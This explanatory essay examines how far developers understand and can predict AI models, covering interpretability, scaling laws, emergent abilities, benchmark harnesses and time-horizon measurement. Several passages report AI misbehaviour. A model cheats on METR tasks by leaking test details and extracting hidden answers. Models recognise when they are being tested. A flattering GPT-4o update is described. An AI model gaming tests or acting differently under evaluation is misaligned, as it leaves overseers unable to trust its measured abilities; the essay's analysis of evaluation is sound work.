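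The third step uses the example of a surgeon. A hospital checks that she has passed her examinations and practised under supervision, and it monitors her results, but it does not ask for a theory of how her brain produces each decision. Patients can sue her, and a regulator can stop her from operating. Altman made a related comparison in Geneva in 2024, according to Salvaggio: nobody understands another person's brain neuron by neuron, but we can still ask people to explain why they think something. This comparison is weaker because a model's explanation may leave out what produced its answer. Konrad and colleagues themselves cite research in which models often used a hint from the researchers without mentioning it.

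People who think developers understand their systems well enough can also point to a case where looking inside a model did not help much. In a clinical setting, researchers could detect information about a hazard in a model's internal activity 53 percentage points more often than the model acted on it in its answers, and detecting the information did not make the model use it.

In place of an explanation, Konrad and colleagues propose six conditions. The system must have a defined area of use, outputs that others can check, monitoring after release, a named person or body responsible for it, a way for people to challenge its decisions, and a procedure for withdrawing it. Each condition *v*ᵢ scores 1 if a deployment meets it and 0 if it does not, and the overall result is the lowest of the six:

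*V* = min(*v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*₆)

*V* is defined as the minimum score across the conditions so that a strong result on one condition cannot make up for the absence of another. A hospital system that met every condition except monitoring would average 0.83, but its *V* would be zero, and the hospital could not use it.

Konrad and colleagues rate five existing regimes against the conditions in their rule, covering medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice, and find each weak on at least one. Medicine is weak on monitoring. A review of documents for 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration found that only 62 (9 per cent) contained a prospective study of how the device performs after release. Konrad and colleagues present the ratings as an illustration, not a measurement, but the ratings make it hard to argue that existing outside checks are good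 enough for AI to do without an explanation.

The comparison with drugs has a further problem. Suppose that 3,000 patients take a drug in a trial and none of them has a certain severe reaction. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases at all would be

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

so doctors can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But this holds only for patients like those in the trial who take the drug in a similar way. That is a reasonable restriction for a painkiller, which comes as a pill with a stated dose and a short list of uses. A developer can try 3,000 prompts on a chatbot and do the same sum, but the public will use it for tax advice, love letters and computer code, in languages and at lengths that the sample may not have included. Some users will also search deliberately for a prompt that makes it fail.

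Konrad and colleagues would reply that this is why permission should cover only a particular use. That works for a hospital that buys a model to summarise patient notes, but less well for a general chatbot, whose selling point is that people can ask it anything.

A drug also stays the same after its trials, whereas developers keep changing their models. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because it was extremely flattering to users. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* notes that the update had been tested before release and that users' reports revealed the problem. Goodfire works on interpretability, so it has an interest in citing this episode, but Konrad and colleagues also cite it to show how fragile evaluation is.

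Unlike a drug, an AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested. In research that Konrad and colleagues cite, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, given one record of a test and one of ordinary use, could in effect pick out the test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people. Horvitz and West fear that such a model might behave well only in tests. Konrad and colleagues grant that looking inside a model is probably the most direct way to find out whether it has deceptive aims. They rightly add that finding such an aim is not the same as correcting it, and point to the 53-point gap. But a developer who found a deceptive aim and could not remove it would at least know not to release the model.

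Looking inside a model can also improve the tests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient* (2024) points out that most outside auditors of leading models have only been able to send prompts and read the replies. Auditors with access to the parameters and activations can mount stronger attacks on a model and train it further to see what it can be made to do. Testing and interpretability are partly the same work, so anyone who relies on tests has a reason to want both.

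### Does the mystery help to sell AI?

Bender and Hanna (2025) open the first chapter of *The AI Con* with a scathing account of the Senate forum at which Casado declared the problem solved. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began by asking attendees for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity, and the answers ranged from zero to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna say that such numbers come from fantasy rather than data, and that they let powerful people picture themselves as heroes while ignoring harm to others. They contrast this with the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his young daughters in 2020 because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to footage of a thief.

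This criticism is about predictions of doom, and a person can admit to not understanding a model without predicting doom. But Bender sees a commercial benefit in such predictions, and talk of mystery could bring the same benefit. If AI could take over the world, as Bender paraphrases the thought on social media, "it must be something amazing". She has also said that companies use "AI" to mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", a remark quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026).

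Salvaggio argues that the idea of AI as a black box helps sell it. Customers would normally consider a product shoddy if its maker couldn't control it, but if that lack of control inspires awe, it becomes a reason to buy. He cites an interview in which Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why more computing power and data make a model intelligent, and Amodei replied that "we still don't know". Salvaggio thinks models have not become intelligent, so in his view Amodei was using ignorance to make something that never happened seem mysterious.

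*When the "Black Box Problem" Becomes the Default Message* distinguishes things that nobody can know from things that people could find out with enough effort and money. It accuses AI companies of blurring the two to avoid answering awkward questions with evidence. Salvaggio gives the example of Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk had promised would seek the truth about the universe. Much of its distinctive manner turned out to come from a line in its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company gives a model before the user types anything, which told it to offer "truthful and based insights". Anyone at the company could have looked that up without doing any research. Companies' secrecy about such facts is a separate matter from the limits on what they can find out.

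Having a motive to say something does not make it false, though, and Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, had a commercial motive for telling governments the opposite. Salvaggio also agrees with Amodei that developers do not understand the inner workings of their models. Salvaggio calls a model "an impenetrable cluster of numerical values" and wants companies to be open about their data and design decisions even while it remains unclear how the models work.

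The charge that developers admit ignorance as marketing is most useful when they do not specify what they don't know. When a company says it does not know why its chatbot insulted someone, it is fair to ask whether it has checked the system prompt, the training data and the record of the conversation. If it has and still cannot explain the insult, there is little reason to call the admission marketing.

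### Where the two sides disagree

Hardly anyone on either side denies that developers know the code and the training method, or claims to know what most individual parameters do. The remaining disagreements are narrower:

1. Scaling laws predict a model's error before training, but it is disputed how far developers can also predict which abilities it will have.
2. Those who trust testing think that good results on a sample of tasks can justify using a model, while their opponents doubt that the results carry over to tasks, users and attacks outside the sample.
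3. Researchers can explain parts of what happens inside a model, and they disagree about whether those parts are, or soon will be, enough to catch dangerous faults.
4. Some people think that a model only continues text in a way that suits the prompt, and others that it may have learned goals which its developers did not choose and cannot reliably detect.
5. Recommenders, advertising systems and risk scores have simpler objectives than chatbots, which may or may not mean that the companies running them know what they are doing to people.
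6. One side treats opacity mainly as a consequence of how machine learning works, and the other as something that companies choose when they keep secrets or pass over simpler models.

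## Can abilities be predicted before training?

Before training a large language model, developers can predict with some accuracy how well it will guess the next word. Because they can seldom afford to train such a model twice, they train many small ones, fit a curve to the results and extend it to estimate the large model's error. That error is an average over all kinds of text, so it may be of little use for predicting particular abilities, such as adding numbers or writing working code.

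### Predicting the error

The most widely used scaling law is

*L*(*p*, *d*) = ε + ζ/*p*^ι + η/*d*^κ

*L* is the average error per token at the end of pre-training, *p* is the number of parameters (not a probability), and *d* is the number of tokens in the training text. The Greek letters are constants that researchers fit to real training runs, and η here is not the step size in the training rule.

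- ε is the error that would remain if the model and its training text were unlimited. It is above zero because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue.
- ζ/*p*^ι is the extra error that comes from the model's limited size.
- η/*d*^κ is the extra error that comes from having seen a limited amount of text.

The constants ζ and η set how large the two penalties are, and the exponents ι and κ set how fast they shrink. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters. They used their results to design Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. With constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later fitted to part of the same data, the formula gives Chinchilla an error of

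*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/(70 billion)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 trillion)^0.3658

= 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.97

An error of 1.97 means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 per cent, taking the geometric average. Gopher, an earlier model, took about as much computing power to train but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. The formula predicts an error of 2.00 for Gopher, which is higher than for Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

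These laws summarize experiments, and the experiments can be misleading. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers who followed the earlier advice trained their models on too little text.

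Hoffmann and colleagues made a mistake too. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of their data points from a published chart and found that the published formula did not fit them. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the constants, and their fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the paper's lead authors later confirmed. Even without the rounding, the faulty constants implied that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants imply about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla, which was based on two other methods in the original paper.

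### From error to skill

The formula gives Chinchilla and Gopher errors that differ by less than 0.03. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. The formula does not indicate that such a small difference in error would correspond to a 7-point difference on a test, or which other skills would improve.

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) was an early and clear statement of this problem. It was written by researchers at Anthropic, several of whom had helped to discover the scaling laws. They argued that large models have a predictable average error but also specific abilities that nobody can predict. One of their examples was three-digit addition by GPT-3 models of different sizes. Every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters was right less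 than 1 per cent of the time. A model with 13 billion was right 8 per cent of the time, and the full model, with 175 billion, was right 80 per cent of the time. The smaller models' results gave little reason to expect the full model's.

They compared the average error to the climate and a single ability to the weather. A season's average temperature is easier to forecast than the temperature on a given day, because individual days vary much more than the average does. In the same way, any one task is a tiny part of what a model does. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to a three-digit sum, and that a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 1 per cent to 80 per cent. Its average error falls by

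ln(0.80/0.01)/1,000,000 ≈ 0.000004

The model has gone from useless at addition to fairly good at it, but no one would notice this on a scaling curve.

Ganguli and colleagues thought that companies build larger models because the smooth curve makes them look like a safe investment, but that the models' unpredictable abilities make it hard to foresee what will happen when people use them.

### What OpenAI predicted for GPT-4

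OpenAI tried to forecast both error and skill for GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how it fitted a simpler law,

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

where *C* is the computing power used in training and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted constants. The models used for the fit had at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the training run began, without looking at any partial results, and it matched GPT-4's final error closely. The error in question was on OpenAI's own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data.

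To predict skill, OpenAI used HumanEval, a set of problems in which a model writes short Python programs. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. It then extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished, using only information from before the training started. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

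This is the best evidence that developers can sometimes predict a useful ability. But the method works only if the smaller models occasionally succeed, because OpenAI predicted the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined when a pass rate is zero. A forecaster could extrapolate from a model that solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts, but measuring that rate takes hundreds of thousands of attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that very low pass rates are "difficult or impossible to estimate", and left out every problem that at least one of its models never solved. Outsiders also can't verify that OpenAI made the forecasts before it had the results, because it published both together and withheld the model's size and training data.

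The same report describes a case in which extending the trend from earlier models would have given the wrong prediction. A contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize had collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. One of them, Hindsight Neglect, tests whether a model can tell if someone was right to take a bet. Suppose that a woman has a 90 per cent chance of losing $100 and a 10 per cent chance of winning $5. Taking the bet is a mistake even if she wins, because on average she can expect to lose $89.50. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model first sees solved examples in which good bets always win and bad bets always lose, and then has to judge a bet that turned out the other way. Larger models were more likely to judge the bet by its outcome, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI cited this as a sign that some capabilities "remain hard to predict".

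### Are the jumps real?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that appeared only in larger models. On several tests, performance stayed close to random guessing while the computing power used in training grew many times over, then rose well above it. Some ways of using a model followed the same pattern, such as asking it to write out its reasoning, which helped only at about 100 billion parameters and above. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. They also noted that the size at which an ability appears can vary, since better training data could bring it out in a smaller model.

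Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, which argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. They wrote that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous metrics show smooth and predictable change (quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, 2025).

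A ten-step problem graded only on its final answer illustrates their point. If each step succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others, the final answer is right with probability *q*¹⁰.

| Chance that each step is right (*q*) | Chance that the whole answer is right (*q*¹⁰) | −ln(*q*¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 2.23 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1.05 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.10 |

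At *q* = 0.5, the model would get about one answer in a thousand right and would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions. If *q* rose to 0.8, a large improvement, its score would still be only 11 per cent. The next improvement of the same kind would then look like a sudden leap. The last column shows steadier progress, because its figure roughly halves whenever the chance of a mistake in each step halves. OpenAI's use of the logarithm of the pass rate had the same advantage.

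This explains how an ability can seem to appear suddenly when it has been improving all along. A developer who measured the individual steps would have had some warning. But the warning may be imprecise, because small errors in forecasting each step compound when all ten steps must be right. If the forecast for *q* is 0.95, give or take 0.03, the chance of a correct answer could be anywhere from 43 to 82 per cent. The developer also has to know what the steps are and to have thought of testing for the ability.

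Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation in 2022. On six of their tasks, the model's error on the correct answer fell as the model got larger, even while its test score stayed near chance. They did not think this settled the matter, because it did not let them predict the size at which the score would start to rise. They also pointed out that many of the jumps were on classification tasks, where the model only has to choose an answer, with no long chain of steps to get wrong.

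Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) raised a stronger objection in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They plotted test results against pre-training error instead of size, using models saved at intermediate points in training. On MMLU and C-Eval, another multiple-choice test, they used two continuous measures alongside right-or-wrong marking: the probability the model gave to the correct choice, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer. On all three measures, performance improved sharply once pre-training error fell below a certain threshold. They concluded that continuous measures "cannot eliminate the observed tipping point".

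Schaeffer and his colleagues accepted that some real discontinuities might exist and encouraged researchers to look for them inside the models, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025). Researchers have found at least one there. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) describes a study by Olsson and colleagues of 34 models as they trained. After about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, every model with more than one layer abruptly became much better at using earlier text to predict what came next. At the same time, it formed circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it.

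That jump was real, but it happened at about the same stage in every model, so a developer who had seen it in a small model could expect it in a large one. A sudden change can therefore be predictable, but prediction is harder when no model has yet crossed the threshold. A developer may be able to forecast when the next model's error will fall to a given value, but the curve does not show at which values new abilities will appear. OpenAI's chief scientist has admitted to this kind of ignorance about the range of error that its models are approaching.

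### How often the trend holds

The examples in this dispute are mostly ones that somebody chose because they were striking. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, looked instead at all 46 tasks that an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues had used. For each task, they checked whether the models' scores followed a simple law,

*y* = *a*e^(*cx*) + *b*

where *x* is the model's error on text kept for checking, *y* is its score on the task, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. If the law holds, a forecaster can measure small models, fit the constants and extend the curve. It held closely for 18 tasks, or 39 per cent. They divided the other 28 into five patterns:

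| Pattern | What happens to the score as models improve at prediction |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse. |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction, for example rising and then falling. |
| Noisy | It improves, but with so much scatter that the curve is a poor guide. |
| Trendless | It shows no clear relation to the error. |
| Breakthrough | It stays low and then climbs steeply, in an S-shaped curve. |

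The 61 per cent of abilities outside the 39 per cent figure may still be predictable in principle. Scores on a breakthrough task also follow a curve, but it is hard to fit before they start to climb. Some of the patterns also depend on how researchers set up the test. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in the data from Gadre and colleagues but followed a clean scaling law in data from another group, which used a different number of answer choices, among other differences. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the other group's models showed no trend because they were too similar in error. The trend did appear in the models from Gadre and colleagues, which covered a wider range.

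This sensitivity makes the result weaker evidence against scaling laws, but a forecaster still does not know in advance whether the chosen setup will work. Even the choice of text used to measure error can affect the comparison. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one training dataset looked better than another when the researchers measured error on ordinary web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Lourie, Hu and Cho say that their results describe current practice and that better methods may overcome the difficulty. They also used data from only two earlier projects, which may share biases.

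Other results are more encouraging. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained on the same data have matching abilities whenever they have the same error, even if they differ in size, architecture or how they split text into tokens. Lourie, Cho and colleagues build on this finding to argue that a developer comparing two designs can pick the one that reaches a given error with less compute, because it will also need less compute to reach the same abilities.

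If two models have the same error, such as 1.97, a developer can test one to learn what to expect from the other. But before the first model reaches 1.90, the developer has no model with that error to test. The match between error and abilities also breaks down when the training data changes, as it often does from one commercial model to the next. The finding also does not cover reinforcement learning after pre-training, which can change what a model does without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

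Lourie, Cho and colleagues also investigated why scaling laws often seem to fail in small models. Before each training run, developers choose settings such as the step size, and a poor choice can spoil the result. The researchers fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters, tiny by commercial standards, and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they found no law. With 64 they found an imprecise law, and with 256 an accurate one. Small models were more sensitive to the choice of settings than large ones. At 4 million parameters, only 7.9 per cent of the combinations came close to the best possible error, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million.

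Careful work can therefore recover a law that careless work would miss, but the law still predicts only error, and it is reliable only near the sizes of the models used to fit it. When the researchers fitted it to separate samples of runs, the curves agreed well around the small models and diverged at larger sizes. For a very large model, the two penalties in the formula become small and ε dominates, but small models reveal little about ε. Lourie, Cho and colleagues consider error a reliable guide for improving a model, but not for predicting its capabilities.

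Forecasts improve considerably once training has started. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network that used the first 20 per cent of a training run to predict a model's test scores over the rest. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped formula, even though the researchers had given the formula the models' true future error. The network was off by only half a point on HellaSwag, which asks how a description continues, but by 5.3 points on BoolQ, not much better than the 7 points from always guessing the average score.

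A company could use such a tool to stop a training run that was likely to produce a dangerous ability. It would still have to start the run to get the forecast, and it would need a test for that ability. The tool is also a neural network, and nobody has explained its parameters either.

### Human forecasts

People can also forecast abilities by judgement, without fitting a curve to each one, but they have made mistakes. GPT-3, given a single example, did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the cause might be the model's architecture or training objective, and proposed building a model that reads text in both directions. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM, a larger model with 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance without any such change, so more scale was enough to fix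 the failure.

The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions about AI from specialists and from superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve on benchmarks such as MMLU and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. This is evidence that knowledge of the field is not enough to foresee what models will do. It is weaker evidence about scaling laws, because the score AI reaches by a given date depends on how much companies spend and what new methods they invent, as well as on what a model of a given size can do.

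Errors in the same direction are easier to correct than random ones. A forecaster who knows that experts have been too cautious can expect faster progress than they predict, but this does not help identify which ability will arrive next.

### What each side can claim

Some successful predictions support the view that developers understand their systems well enough. Companies can forecast the average error of a model that uses thousands of times more computing power than the ones they have tried. They can also forecast some test scores if smaller models sometimes pass the test and the training data and methods stay much the same. Some of the most famous surprises would have been less surprising if researchers had given partial credit for partly correct answers. Companies now know this, so they have less excuse for failing to predict an ability that grew steadily in their smaller models.

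Their opponents can reply that each of these forecasts was for an existing test. People discovered only after GPT-3's release that it reasons better when it writes out its steps, and a forecast of its test scores would not have revealed this. No one has a method for listing everything a model will be able to do, which is a different task from predicting its score on a known test.

In *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, Nolfi (2023) suggests that there may at least be a limit to the abilities a model can develop. He argues that a model that learns only to predict human writing needs only the abilities of the people who wrote it, so it should not develop any that are unknown to humankind. He adds that it could still exceed human performance or behave in undesirable ways. His argument does not extend to systems that learn by trial and error, such as AlphaZero, which learned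 the board game Go by playing against itself. Current language models are also trained with reinforcement learning, which is a form of trial and error, so the limit may not hold for them.

In its 2023 report, OpenAI said it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before large training runs began, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. A public record of such predictions, including the failed ones, would be better evidence of how much developers can foresee than any example they choose to publish afterwards.

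## Does testing show what a finished model can do?

Once training ends, developers can give a model a task and see whether it succeeds, instead of forecasting what it can do. A model that solves the task by fair means has the ability. When a model fails, testers can't tell from the failure alone whether it lacks the ability or they haven't found the right way to bring it out.

Let *s*(*e*) be the model's score on a test under a setup *e*, which covers the prompt, the tools and everything else that the testers choose. The model's true level of ability is the best score that any setup would produce:

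*C* = max *s*(*e*), over all possible setups *e*

Testers can try only a few setups. The model can do at least as well as their best result, but they do not know how much better it could do in a setup they did not try.

GPT-3 is the classic example of how a test can miss what a finished model can do. After its release, people found that it did better when it wrote out its reasoning, even though its parameters had not changed. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it produces, so to answer immediately it must solve the problem in a single pass through its layers. If it first writes 100 tokens of working, it gets 100 more passes, and each can build on what the earlier ones wrote. A tester who had asked only for immediate answers would have scored those answers accurately but badly underestimated what the model could do.

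### What changes a score

Testers choose the tools as well as the prompt, and a score from a test with tools measures the model and its tools together. ARC Prize, a non-profit that tests models on unfamiliar puzzle games, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a place to run code it had written. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote separate programs for one maze game to find routes, handle combat and predict the movements of patrols.

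A model also needs surrounding software, which testers call a harness or scaffold. This software passes the task to the model, carries out the actions the model chooses and controls how much of the history the model receives at the next step.

Further training can also raise a score, for example by teaching the model the test's format or teaching it not to refuse. A model that refuses to write an attack program scores zero whether or not it could write one, so developers sometimes give testers a version with fewer restrictions.

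Then there is the computing budget, which limits how long the model may reason and how many times it may try. Suppose that a model solves a problem in 30 per cent of attempts, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that it succeeds at least once in ten is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

This model is poor for a user who needs a reliable answer the first time, but very good for an attacker who needs to break in only once.

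### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the surrounding software can matter. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) says the company was "puzzled", because the same model had solved longstanding open problems in mathematics. Its researchers looked at the attempts and found that the test harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted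 the oldest part.

OpenAI changed two test settings to match those in its own products, so that the model kept its reasoning and the software summarised the history when it grew too long instead of cutting it off. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. Although OpenAI had built the model, it needed an investigation to find out that the earlier low score came largely from the way the test was set up.

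The gap was even wider for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, when ARC Prize published two sets of results for the model on the same day. ARC Prize's Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model selects. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses OpenAI's method of condensing a long history.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
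|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The best result also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000. In the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning effort as with a little, so more computing did not always help.

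Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a warning from independent researchers that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. That does not seem to explain this gap, because ARC Prize's two harnesses differ in what the model can remember between moves. A person playing the games would remember their own plans without any special arrangement.

ARC Prize defends both figures on the grounds that they measure different things. The standard harness compares models under identical conditions, and the adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. Much of the press, including The Next Web by its own admission, mixed the two by comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent, from the adapter, with Sol's 7.8 per cent, from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, which is still a very large improvement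 over Sol. The higher figure is the better measure of what Astra can do, but even that is only a lower bound on what it could do in other games.

### Eleven hours or 270

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tries to express ability in a unit that people can grasp. The 50 per cent time horizon, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it, is the length of task that a model would complete half the time. Length here means how long a human expert takes, not how long the model works. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to do most of them. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

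*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *P* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance on a half-hour task, 50 per cent on a two-hour task and 20 per cent on an eight-hour task.

The curve averages very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

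In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests that would be run on its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR had to decide how to count such runs. To see why this matters, suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, solving three honestly, cheating on five and failing two.

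- If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 3 out of 10, or 30 per cent.
- If cheating counts as success, the rate is 8 out of 10, or 80 per cent.
- If the testers discard the attempts with cheating, the rate is 3 out of 5, or 60 per cent.

A higher success rate on long tasks shifts the fitted curve to the right and lengthens the horizon. For the real model, METR (2026) got 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, which is its usual practice. When it counted cheating as success, it got more than 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. When it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, it got 71 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

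METR does not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, because too few of them are that long. Excluding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Each way of counting also rests on an unchecked assumption. Marking a cheat as a failure is fair under the rules, but it assumes the model could not have done the task honestly, when it may have found a quicker way. Marking it as a success assumes the model could have done the task honestly. Leaving it out assumes that the tasks on which the model cheated were otherwise like the rest.

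The 11.3-hour figure would place Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, and below Anthropic's later Claude Mythos Preview, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR instead judged the model by the long-term trend and by results from other tests, which OpenAI had shared. This evidence persuaded METR that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals in software and research, so METR did not believe the model could fully automate AI research.

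Human times are another source of error. METR takes the average time of the people who succeeded at a task and treats it as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for people who failed, and the horizons rose by 28 to 47 per cent. If the human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The time it takes for horizons to double was much less sensitive, changing by less than 10 per cent in every variation. An error that makes every task look longer raises all the models' horizons together, so it has little effect on the rate of progress.

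A model's time horizon also depends on whether it may write out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without a chain of thought on a different set of tasks and estimated its 50 per cent horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same project had earlier forecast that horizons without a chain of thought might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate for Astra is rough because the model could solve nearly all of this project's tasks too.

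### Faulty questions

A test can also mark correct answers as wrong. SWE-bench Verified, for years a leading test of programming, has 500 problems taken from real software projects, and automatic checks decide whether a model has solved each one. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them had checks that could reject a correct solution, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole test.

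OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. This can make the test overstate a model's ability rather than understate it, because a model that remembers a published solution can pass without being able to solve a new problem of the same kind. So a success proves an ability only if the problem was new to the model and the model did not cheat.

Epoch AI, a research institute, had similar trouble with FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. In June 2026 it issued a corrected version that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98 per cent on the hardest tier of the corrected set. When models solved only a few of the problems, testers could easily mistake an error in the answer key for a problem that was too hard for the models. Errors matter more as scores approach 100 per cent,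 because they account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

METR (2026) removed 15 tasks and changed 53 for the version of its test introduced in January 2026, generally because they were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. When it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with new tasks and new software, most of the results fell within the old margins of error. Those margins were wide, but this is some evidence that the faulty tasks had not distorted the overall findings.

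### When a company needs an upper bound

Tests give a lower bound on what a model can do, which can be enough for someone choosing a model for a job. But a company deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release needs to know the most it could do, and the company cannot establish that from tests the model fails.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal safety policy, sets capability levels in areas such as cybersecurity, the highest of which is Critical. According to Reuters, OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. This meant only that OpenAI lacked the evidence to say the model was below Critical. On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached Critical. OpenAI had tightened its controls on Astra in the meantime, which is reasonable when tests show only the minimum a model can do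 and its actual abilities might be far greater.

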